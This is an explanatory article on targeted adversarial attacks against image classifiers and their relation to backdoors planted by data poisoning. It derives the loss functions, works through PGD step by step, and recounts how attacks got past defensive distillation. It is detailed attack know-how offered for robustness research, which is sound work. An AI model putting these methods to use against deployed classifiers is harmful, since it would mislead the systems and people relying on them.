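# Targeted adversarial attacks under a norm bound, and what they reveal about backdoors

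## What is a targeted adversarial attack, and how does it differ from a backdoor?

A targeted adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model output a particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Usually the model is an image classifier, and the change is too faint for a person to notice. A backdoor also makes a model output the attacker's chosen label, but someone creates it by tampering with the model's training, so that the finished model gives that label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. One can also run a targeted attack on a model that already has a backdoor, using the backdoor's label as the target.

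Attacks on learned classifiers predate deep learning, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point to early work on spam filters. The modern subject begins with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that people often could not see the difference. Their search was already targeted, since it looked for the nearest image that the network would put in a chosen class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, and every input moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction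 raises the output, the output rises by εmn. An image has thousands of inputs, so this change can be large even though no single input has moved by more than ε.

### From pixels to a label

The classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, x, with one entry for each red, green and blue value at each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Most of the network is a feature extractor, which turns x into a shorter list of internal measurements, the features φ(x). *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored image models, uses classifiers in which φ(x) has 512 entries.

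The final layer turns features into class scores, called logits:

z = Wφ(x) + b

The matrix W has one row per class. Each row multiplies the features by its own weights and adds them up, and b supplies a fixed offset for each class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest logit. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the first class. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so an attacker can promote the third class either by raising its logit or by lowering the others.

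The cross-entropy loss on a label measures how badly the model predicts it, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 for the first class and 2.41 for the third, and it would be zero for a class with probability one. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack leaves the weights unchanged and, in its standard form, adjusts x to lower the loss on the wrong label.

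### How large a change counts as small

Write x′ for the changed image and δ = x′ − x for the change, or perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures of its size in common use:

- The l0 measure counts how many pixels differ at all, however much each one moved.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It can stay low when many pixels each move slightly.
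- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it acts as a budget for each value separately, and the attacker may spend that budget everywhere at once.

Carlini and Wagner don't judge which of these norms is best, and say that none matches human perception perfectly. Most work on these attacks uses l-infinity, with the limit written as ε.

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, so the usual bound, ε = 8/255, lets each value change by up to eight levels in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11 because values can't go below 0. Each value therefore has up to 17 possible settings. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so as many as 17^3072 distinct images can lie within the bound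 around one photograph. Abad and colleagues also test 16/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, a value can move by about an eighth of the full scale.

Whether a change counts as small depends heavily on the norm. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, all 1,024 pixels change, the l2 distance is about 1.74 and the l-infinity distance is 0.03. If the attacker instead paints a white 3 × 3 square over a black corner of the same image, only nine pixels change, but the l2 distance is about 5.2 and the l-infinity distance, which is the one most attacks limit, is 1, the largest possible.

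### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any incorrect label. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks weaker. They describe them as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack toward every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input.

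Some labels are easier to reach than others from a given image, so a success rate means little without the rule for choosing the target. Carlini and Wagner use three rules. In the average case, they pick the target at random from the incorrect labels. In the best case, they attack every incorrect label and report the easiest one to reach, and in the worst case they report the hardest. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they sample 100 targets to save time. The best case can make an attack look stronger than it is, because images the model already gets wrong need no change. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, this applies to a fifth of the images.

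In backdoor research, the backdoor's designer picks one target label, y_t, for every image instead of following any of these rules. Abad and colleagues use class 0 throughout. A success rate toward class 0 measures how reachable that one label is, and it could fall anywhere between the best-case and worst-case rates for the same model.

Carlini and Wagner also assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has complete access to the network's architecture and parameters. This access lets the attacker compute the gradient and use it to determine whether slightly increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as realistic because earlier work had shown that an attacker without this access can train a substitute model, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against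 the real target.

### What a backdoor is

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) points out that training a large network is expensive, so many users send the job to an outside company or download a finished model. The user accepts the model if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. A malicious trainer can pass this check and still hide a second behaviour in the weights. The usual method is data poisoning, in which the trainer adds the trigger to a fraction of the training images, changes their labels to the attacker's choice, and trains as normal on the mixture of altered and unaltered images.

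Gu and colleagues backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a validation test would not have revealed the attack. When the square was present, the model classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

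A backdoor attacker doesn't need to control training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images to the training set. They added 57 poisoned pictures of people in a certain pair of sunglasses to a face-recognition system's training set of about 600,000 images. The system then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the target person.

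That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of changed inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Targeted adversarial attacks are measured the same way, using perturbed images instead of triggered ones. Even a model without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero. Abad and colleagues put triggers on images for clean models, which had never trained on poisoned data, and found an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100. These rates are roughly what chance would give with ten and a hundred classes.

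### Five kinds of trigger

Later designers have mostly tried to make the trigger harder to see or harder to reconstruct. Five designs come up repeatedly:

- BadNets stamps a patch on the image, which in the experiments of Abad and colleagues is a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom-right corner.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint picture k over the whole image by the formula (1 − α)x + αk, for example a Hello Kitty cartoon with α = 0.2.
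- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it.
- Input-Aware, an earlier design that Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, describe, uses a second network to generate a separate trigger for each image.
- BPP, from Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduces the number of colour levels, by default to 5 bits or 32 levels per channel, and scatters the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide the banding.

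These triggers differ widely in l-infinity size. The white square can change a pixel value by the full range. Blend at α = 0.2 can change it by up to 0.2, or 51/255. In BPP, the 32 remaining levels are about eight original levels apart, so rounding alone changes a value by about four at most, though spreading the rounding errors to nearby pixels can add to that. Warping has no such simple bound, because slightly shifting a sharp edge can turn a dark pixel light. A targeted attack with a budget of 8/255 therefore cannot redraw a white square on a dark corner. If it reaches y_t on a BadNets model, it uses a pattern unlike the one in the training data, and only an experiment can show whether that pattern still activates the backdoor.

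In WaNet, Nguyen and Tran choose one warping field and apply it to every image, both during and after training. The pixel differences vary between images only because the same warp moves different content. Abad and colleagues, however, class WaNet with Input-Aware as a sample-specific trigger.

### Where the two threats part

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares adversarial and backdoor attacks. An adversarial attacker acts after training and cannot change the model, while a backdoor attacker acts before or during training, which changes the model's weights. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, which lists evasion (fooling a finished model) separately from poisoning (corrupting what it learns from).

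The difference in timing also affects how much work each use of the attack takes. A targeted attack normally requires a new calculation for each image, using the model's gradients. Planting a backdoor is one-time work, and afterwards anyone who knows a patch trigger can use it without access to the model's weights, as in the Post-it example.

Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in models that no one has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is added by an attacker. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are designed to pick out particular properties of an input and treat them specially.

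Jin and colleagues also say that an adversarial perturbation fits one image, while a backdoor trigger is fixed and works on all images. This is true of BadNets and Blend, but not in general. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern can make an ordinary, unpoisoned classifier mislabel most natural images. Conversely, the Input-Aware trigger is designed to work only on the image it was made for. Nguyen and Tran trained their models to give the correct label when an image carries a trigger made for a different image, and on CIFAR-10 the models did so 88% of the time. They remark that such triggers are hard to tell apart from adversarial noise.

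Some backdoor designers have tried to separate the backdoor from other adversarial perturbations. During training, Wang and colleagues run adversarial attacks toward the target label and use the resulting images as negative examples, so that the model learns to respond to the colour reduction and ignore other small perturbations. Nguyen and Tran similarly train on randomly warped images that the model must still label correctly. They had found that without this step the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. A trained model can therefore respond to a different pattern from the one the attacker put into the training images, even when the attacker controls the whole training process.

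## What problem does the attacker solve?

For each image, a targeted attacker working under an l-infinity bound solves this problem:

minimise over δ: CE(f(x + δ), y_t)

subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here f is the trained classifier, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and only δ varies. Abad and colleagues treat this as the standard objective, but their formula takes the minimum over x when it should be over δ.

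The first constraint is the budget, and the second keeps the result a valid image. Together they limit each colour value to its own interval, from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). This makes the l-infinity bound easy to enforce, because an optimiser that steps outside the allowed region only has to move each stray value back to the nearest end of its interval.

The attacker wants y_t to have the highest probability, and cross-entropy is a stand-in for that goal. Success is either true or false, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. The loss has a slope everywhere, but it tracks success only loosely. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 (ln 2) means the target has more than half the probability, so the attack has worked. A loss above 2.30 (ln 10) means the attack has failed, because the winning class always has at least a tenth of the probability. Between these values, the attack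 may have worked or failed. The problem is also non-convex, so an optimiser can stop at a poor δ, and a failed attack doesn't rule out an allowed change that reaches y_t.

### Changing the sign and the label

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

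θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes, and E takes the average over images. The inner maximisation is an attack, which looks for the allowed change that makes the model worst at predicting the correct label. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

The inner attack is untargeted. Turning it into a targeted attack takes two edits: y becomes y_t, and the maximum becomes a minimum. Making only one of them backfires. Minimising the loss on y makes the model more certain of the right answer, and maximising the loss on y_t drives the image away from the target. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, set out both versions for an attack that takes a single gradient step:

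untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇CE(f(x), y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇CE(f(x), y_t))

Some authors write the targeted attack as maximising the negated loss, which is the same problem as minimising the loss. For example, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) maximise −CE toward y_t in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*.

If no change in S can make a model mislabel an image, then no change in S can make it output y_t, unless y_t is the correct label. Robustness to untargeted attacks therefore implies robustness to targeted ones, but not the reverse. The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues aim for covers only changes in S. At ε = 8/255, S doesn't include adding a white square to a dark corner, so a model could be perfectly robust in their sense and still respond to a BadNets trigger.

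### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner start from a different question. They don't set a budget and ask whether the attack succeeds within it. They ask for the smallest change that gives the target label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f labelling x + δ as y_t, and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1

Optimisers handle the condition on the label badly, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function g that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and add g to the objective with a weight c:

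minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

They tried seven versions of g on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the size of the changes by l2 distance. For random targets, cross-entropy always reached the target but needed an average distance of 4.35. The largest other logit minus the target logit also always succeeded, and needed only 3.47. The same difference taken between softmax probabilities instead of logits succeeded just 44% of the time. They settled on the logit version, the margin loss, with one addition:

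g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

Here t is the index of the target class. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks, the loss stops falling as soon as the target logit equals the largest other logit. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue until the target logit is larger by κ, which gives a more confident misclassification. This helps an attacker use an image made on one model to fool another. With two MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, nearly all the images transferred once κ reached about 20.

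Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest weight c that works. If c is too small, the optimiser keeps the change small but never reaches the target, and if c is too large, it reaches the target with a bigger change than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. In their comparison of losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search for c with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, a total of 200,000 steps for one image.

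To keep the pixels valid, they stop optimising δ directly and introduce a new variable w:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. Carlini and Wagner had two reasons to avoid plain clipping. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, because the slope there is zero. The choice made little difference for the margin loss, and clipping after each step did marginally better than tanh (3.41 against 3.47). Carlini and Wagner call clipping after each step "projected gradient descent", but in their paper it only keeps pixels within the valid range and involves no ε.

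### Why the l-infinity version needed a threshold

The recipe above works for l2 distance, but it failed when Carlini and Wagner used the l-infinity norm instead. The gradient of that norm acts only on the largest change. Suppose one value has moved by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The norm penalises only the first, so the optimiser reduces it while the second grows past it. On the next step the reverse happens, and the search can alternate like this without making progress.

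Their solution was to penalise every value that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The published formula omits the absolute value around δ_i, which would leave decreases unpenalised. The threshold τ starts at 1, where it has no effect. Whenever the optimiser finds a solution with every change below τ, the algorithm multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Reducing τ from 1 to 8/255 takes about 33 steps.

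This search produces the final threshold, whereas the attacker chooses ε beforehand. If r is the smallest l-infinity distance at which an image gets the target label, a perfect attack with budget ε succeeds on that image exactly when r ≤ ε. A list of smallest distances for a set of images would therefore give the attack success rate at every budget. Real optimisers may miss the smallest change, so the distance they find is an upper bound on r. The two kinds of attack also produce different images. With κ = 0, a minimum-distance attack stops at the boundary, where the target barely beats the runner-up. A fixed-budget attack gains nothing by using less than its full budget, and usually pushes well past the boundary.

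The "CW" or "C&W" attack that papers report under an l-infinity bound is usually simpler than the original. Mądry and colleagues, for example, ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates small gradient steps with a return to the allowed region, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. They also ran a variant with κ = 50. Their attack keeps only the loss from Carlini and Wagner's method and drops the distance term, the weight c, the tanh variable and the threshold τ. A "C&W" result with a stated ε and one without it may therefore come from quite different algorithms.

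### Which logits each loss moves

Since only the loss carries over, it is worth working out what the loss changes. Targeted cross-entropy in terms of the logits is

CE = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take the derivative with respect to one logit, z_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the target and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i. So

∂CE/∂z_i = p_i − 1 for the target, and p_i for every other class

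The gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 in the target's place and 0 elsewhere. Minimising the loss therefore raises the target logit in proportion to 1 − p_t and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Because the last layer computes z = Wφ(x) + b, multiplying this gradient by Wᵀ gives the gradient with respect to the features. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo et al., 2023) shows that the attack moves the features toward the target's row of W and away from the other rows, each weighted by its class's probability.

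The margin loss has a simpler gradient. It raises the target logit with strength 1, lowers the strongest rival with strength 1, and leaves all the other classes alone. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, let the first class be the correct one and the third the target. One step of each attack then moves the three logits in these proportions:

| Objective | Change to the three logits | When the effect fades |
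|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy on the correct label (untargeted) | −0.33, +0.24, +0.09 | While the model is confident in the correct label |
| Lower cross-entropy on the target | −0.67, −0.24, +0.91 | Once the model is confident in the target |
| Lower the margin loss | −1, 0, +1 | Never, until the target leads by κ, when it drops to zero |
| Raise the target logit alone | 0, 0, +1 | Never |

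The untargeted attack favours the second class, because that class's logit is already closer to the correct class's. It is also harder to start than the targeted attack. Multiplying the three logits by 100, to get 200, 100 and 0, doesn't change the label the model assigns. But it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers stores it as exactly 1, and the untargeted gradient almost disappears. The targeted gradient becomes −1, 0, +1, the same as for the margin loss.

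Vanishing gradients are therefore a weak reason to prefer the margin loss in a targeted attack, though a good one in an untargeted attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the problem with untargeted attacks on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and the model looked robust until they divided its logits by a constant. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) suggests either dividing the logits in the same way or switching to a target label, even if the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

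How much the loss matters depends on the model. Croce and Hein ran untargeted PGD on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. With the most effective of their standard PGD settings, average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss, making the margin loss the stronger attack by about four points. Yu and colleagues found one CIFAR-10 defence that kept 79.12% accuracy under cross-entropy but only 40.07% under the margin loss. On most of the other CIFAR-10 models in their comparison, the gap was under three points, and cross-entropy was slightly stronger on a few. The average advantage therefore comes partly from a few defences that flatten the untargeted gradient, so it doesn't justify expecting the same advantage in targeted attacks.

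Targeted cross-entropy also has a weakness, which appears after the attack has succeeded. With two classes and a target lead of 6 logits, the losing class has a probability of about 0.0025, and the gradient has shrunk in proportion. Weng and colleagues attacked a standard ImageNet network and saw the target's lead grow quickly at first, then level off at around 10. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 before the softmax kept it growing. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) starts from an older loss that simply raises the target logit. That loss also kept the lead growing, because its gradient never changes. An attacker who only needs this one model to output y_t can ignore the leveling off, but a larger lead makes the image more likely to fool other models too.

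Carlini and Wagner explain cross-entropy's larger distances in their experiments differently. They say its gradient is tiny near the original image and much larger near the boundary, so no single value of c suits the whole search. This is true of a loss built on the probability p_t itself, which is almost flat near zero, but not of minus the logarithm of p_t, whose gradient with respect to the target logit is largest at the start, as the derivation shows. Their measured distances still favour the margin loss, but the reason for the gap is less clear than they suggest.

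### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that appeared to work because of how attackers had written their objective. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defender first trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. That network then labels the training images with probabilities, for example 80% a seven and 20% a one. A second network with the same architecture learns from these soft labels, again at temperature T. The defender sets T to 1 when deploying the second network.

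At T = 100, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack described above.

Carlini and Wagner found that the defence had mainly changed the scale of the logits. During training, the network compensates for the division by T by learning logits about T times larger, and these stay large when T returns to 1. In their MNIST networks, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The softmax then gives a probability of almost exactly 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, and the gradients of those probabilities round to zero.

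The new attacks, which use the margin loss on the logits, reached the target on 100% of images for all three distance measures, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average l-infinity change from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still only about 6/255. On MNIST, the distillation temperature T, varied from 1 to 100, had almost no correlation with the average l2 distance the attack needed.

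The new optimisation method wasn't essential to this result. In a shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the old few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax and making two minor changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Wiyatno and colleagues give the usual account, in which Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated distillation within a year. Katzir and Elovici dispute that the attack deserves the credit. They argue that distillation blocks untargeted attacks but never could block targeted ones, and that even a single targeted gradient step gets past it. The derivation above supports them, because scaling up the logits removes the untargeted gradient but leaves the targeted one at full strength.

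But the few-pixel attack was also targeted, and distillation stopped it. The difference is that, in the tests on distilled networks, the attack used the gradient of the probability p_t, not of log p_t. With respect to p_t's own logit, the slope of p_t is p_t(1 − p_t) and the slope of log p_t is 1 − p_t. When p_t is close to zero, the first slope is also close to zero, while the second is close to 1. Even an attack that uses the logarithm can fail if its code computes the softmax separately, because p_t may round to zero before the code takes the logarithm. This may be why Carlini and Wagner saw an older targeted attack based on cross-entropy fail on distilled networks, though they did not test that explanation.

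Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that a defender can't remove the gradient a targeted attacker uses without making the network impossible to train. A network learns from an image labelled y_t by following the gradient of the cross-entropy on y_t, and the attacker follows that same gradient further back, to the pixels. Their argument is convincing for defences like distillation, which act on the softmax, but less so for defences at the input. Training needs the gradient only as far back as the first layer of weights, so a defender could put a non-differentiable processing step in front of that layer, which would hide the gradient from the attacker and still let the network learn. Wiyatno and colleagues list several defences that hid gradients in this or other ways, and attackers got around them soon after publication.

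## How is the problem solved, step by step?

PGD alternates between taking a small gradient step and projecting the result back into the allowed region. Both steps have exact solutions with short derivations. The targeted version, T-PGD, takes steps that lower the loss on the target label y_t.

### The sign step

Let x′ be the current image and g the gradient of the targeted loss with respect to its colour values. For a small step s, the loss is close to a linear function:

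CE(f(x′ + s), y_t) ≈ CE(f(x′), y_t) + Σ_i g_i s_i

The attacker wants the sum to be as negative as possible while no value moves by more than α. Since this limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can solve for each value separately too. The term g_i s_i can't go below −α|g_i|. It reaches that minimum when s_i is −α for a positive g_i and +α for a negative one. The best step is therefore

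s = −α · sign(g)

and it lowers the linear estimate of the loss by α Σ_i |g_i|. The size of g_i affects how much the loss falls but not how far the value moves, so a value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10.

The step uses the sign of the gradient only because its size is limited in the l-infinity norm. With an l2 limit instead, the best step would be −αg/‖g‖₂, which changes the input most in the coordinates where the gradient is largest in magnitude.

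Goodfellow and colleagues derived the sign rule from a linear model. The rule gives the exact worst-case change for logistic regression, which has only two classes and a linear score. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after one sign step of 0.25. A deep network is only approximately linear close to x′, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

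### Projection is clipping

After a step, some values may lie outside their intervals. Projection replaces the stray image u with the nearest allowed image v, meaning the one that minimises Σ_i (v_i − u_i)². Each term involves one value and one interval, so this problem also splits up. A value inside its interval stays where it is, and any other value moves to the nearer end:

v_i = min( max(u_i, l_i), h_i ), where l_i and h_i are the lower and upper ends of the interval

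The intervals are centred on the original image x. If they were centred on the current image x′, the image could drift further from x with every step.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the same formula for colour values from 0 to 255. Abad and colleagues clip twice, first to within ε of the original value and then to the range from 0 to 1. The result is the same, because the original value already lies between 0 and 1. Under an l2 bound, applying the two limits in turn could miss the nearest allowed image, because that bound limits the combined change across all the values.

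### The T-PGD algorithm

The attacker chooses an image x, a target y_t, a budget ε, a step size α, a number of iterations K and a number of starts R. T-PGD then runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every colour value of x, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call this image x′.
2. Run x′ through the network and compute g, the gradient of CE(f(x′), y_t) with respect to x′.
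3. Replace x′ with x′ − α · sign(g).
4. Clip each value of x′ to the interval from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε).
5. If the network labels x′ as y_t, return x′ and stop.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2, until K iterations have passed.
7. If the image still lacks the target label, go back to step 1 and draw new random numbers. After R failed starts, report a failure.

Stopping at step 5 saves time, but it returns an image that has barely crossed the boundary. An attacker who wants a more confident misclassification runs all K iterations and keeps the image with the lowest loss. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of PGD that returns the best perturbation from the whole run. (The printed update overwrites the previous perturbation, but the paper's text correctly describes adding to it.) Returning the last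 image rather than the best one can make a successful attack fail, because the model may classify the image as the target at one iteration but not a few iterations later.

### A worked example with three pixels

This example uses an "image" of three grey pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and a classifier that computes its logits directly from the pixels. The weights are (6, 2, 0) for class 1, (4, 0, 2) for class 2 and (0, 4, 4) for class 3, with no offsets. The logits start at 4.4, 3.2 and 3.2, so the classifier outputs class 1. The attacker wants it to output class 3, and uses ε = 0.12, α = 0.07 and no random start. So the first pixel may range from 0.48 to 0.72, and the other two from 0.28 to 0.52.

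Softmax gives probabilities of 0.624, 0.188 and 0.188. As the previous section showed, the gradient with respect to the logits is these probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target's, or (0.624, 0.188, −0.812). Multiplying by the weights gives the gradient for each pixel:

- Pixel 1: 6(0.624) + 4(0.188) + 0(−0.812) = 4.50
- Pixel 2: 2(0.624) + 0(0.188) + 4(−0.812) = −2.00
- Pixel 3: 0(0.624) + 2(0.188) + 4(−0.812) = −2.87

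The gradient's signs are (+, −, −), so T-PGD lowers the first pixel by 0.07 and raises the other two by 0.07. All three stay inside their intervals. The gradient at the new image is (3.61, −1.66, −2.30), which has the same signs. The second step would therefore move each pixel 0.14 from its original value, so clipping reduces the change to 0.12.

| Stage | Pixels | Logits | Target minus class 1 | Loss |
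|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 | 4.40, 3.20, 3.20 | −1.20 | 1.67 |
| After step one | 0.53, 0.47, 0.47 | 4.12, 3.06, 3.76 | −0.36 | 1.08 |
| Step two, before clipping | 0.46, 0.54, 0.54 | 3.84, 2.92, 4.32 | +0.48 | 0.62 |
| Step two, after clipping | 0.48, 0.52, 0.52 | 3.92, 2.96, 4.16 | +0.24 | 0.74 |

The attack succeeds even though clipping halves its lead. The first sign step narrowed the gap to class 1 by 0.84, whereas a step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest move was also 0.07, would have narrowed it by only 0.66.

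This model is simple enough to solve completely. Moving all three pixels by t in the directions of the attack raises the target's logit relative to class 1 by 12t, and no other change of that size raises it more. The initial gap is 1.2, so the attack needs a budget slightly above 0.10. The budget of 0.12 is enough, but the attack could still fail with poor settings. For example, with a step size of 0.01 and eight iterations, each pixel would move only 0.08, and the target's logit would still be 0.24 below that of class 1.

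### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the same algorithm with one iteration, a step size of ε and no random start. In the three-pixel example, it reaches (0.48, 0.52, 0.52) and succeeds with a single gradient, because the logits are linear and the gradient's signs never change.

Kurakin and colleagues applied FGSM repeatedly. At each step, they moved each colour value by one level out of 255, then clipped the result to the allowed interval. For a budget of 8 levels they used 10 iterations, two more than needed to reach the edge of the interval. They also introduced a targeted version, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They chose the label with the lowest predicted probability as the target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences,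 describes iterative FGSM as nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start.

The loop makes a large difference on real networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier toward its least likely label, first with a single step and then with the loop. They repeated the test on a classifier they had trained on single-step attacks. The table shows the percentage of images that kept their correct label, with ε in pixel levels out of 255.

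| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One step | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Standard | Iterated | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| On one-step attacks | One step | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| On one-step attacks | Iterated | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

On the standard classifier, raising the budget from 2 to 16 hardly helped the single-step attack. A longer step moves the image further from where the attacker measured the gradient, so the linear estimate gets worse as the budget grows. The iterated attack remeasures the gradient as it goes, so it benefited more from the larger budget. Training on single-step attacks made the classifier look almost immune at ε = 8, but the iterated attack still removed the correct label from 97% of images. These figures don't show how many images reached the target label, since an image can lose its correct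 label and be classified as something else.

Untargeted FGSM can also mislead. Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on images attacked with it and found that the classifier was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack computes its perturbation from the correct label, and the network had learned to recover the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that don't depend on the correct label, such as the least-likely-label attack.

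### How poor settings make an attack look weak

A measured attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on the share of images from which the target class y_t is reachable, because a poor search can overlook perturbations that would work. A low ASR may mean that the target is hard to reach, or only that the attacker chose the settings badly.

The simplest mistake is to use steps that are too few or too small to cover the budget. In K steps of size α, a value can move at most Kα. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem when they attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions. They averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack. FGSM lowered the average to 0.713. Ten-step PGD should be at least as strong because it is iterated, but with α = 0.01 it could move each value by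 at most 0.10, and it lowered the average only to 0.761.

Changing the step size reversed the result:

| Attack | Most a value can travel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 0.713 |
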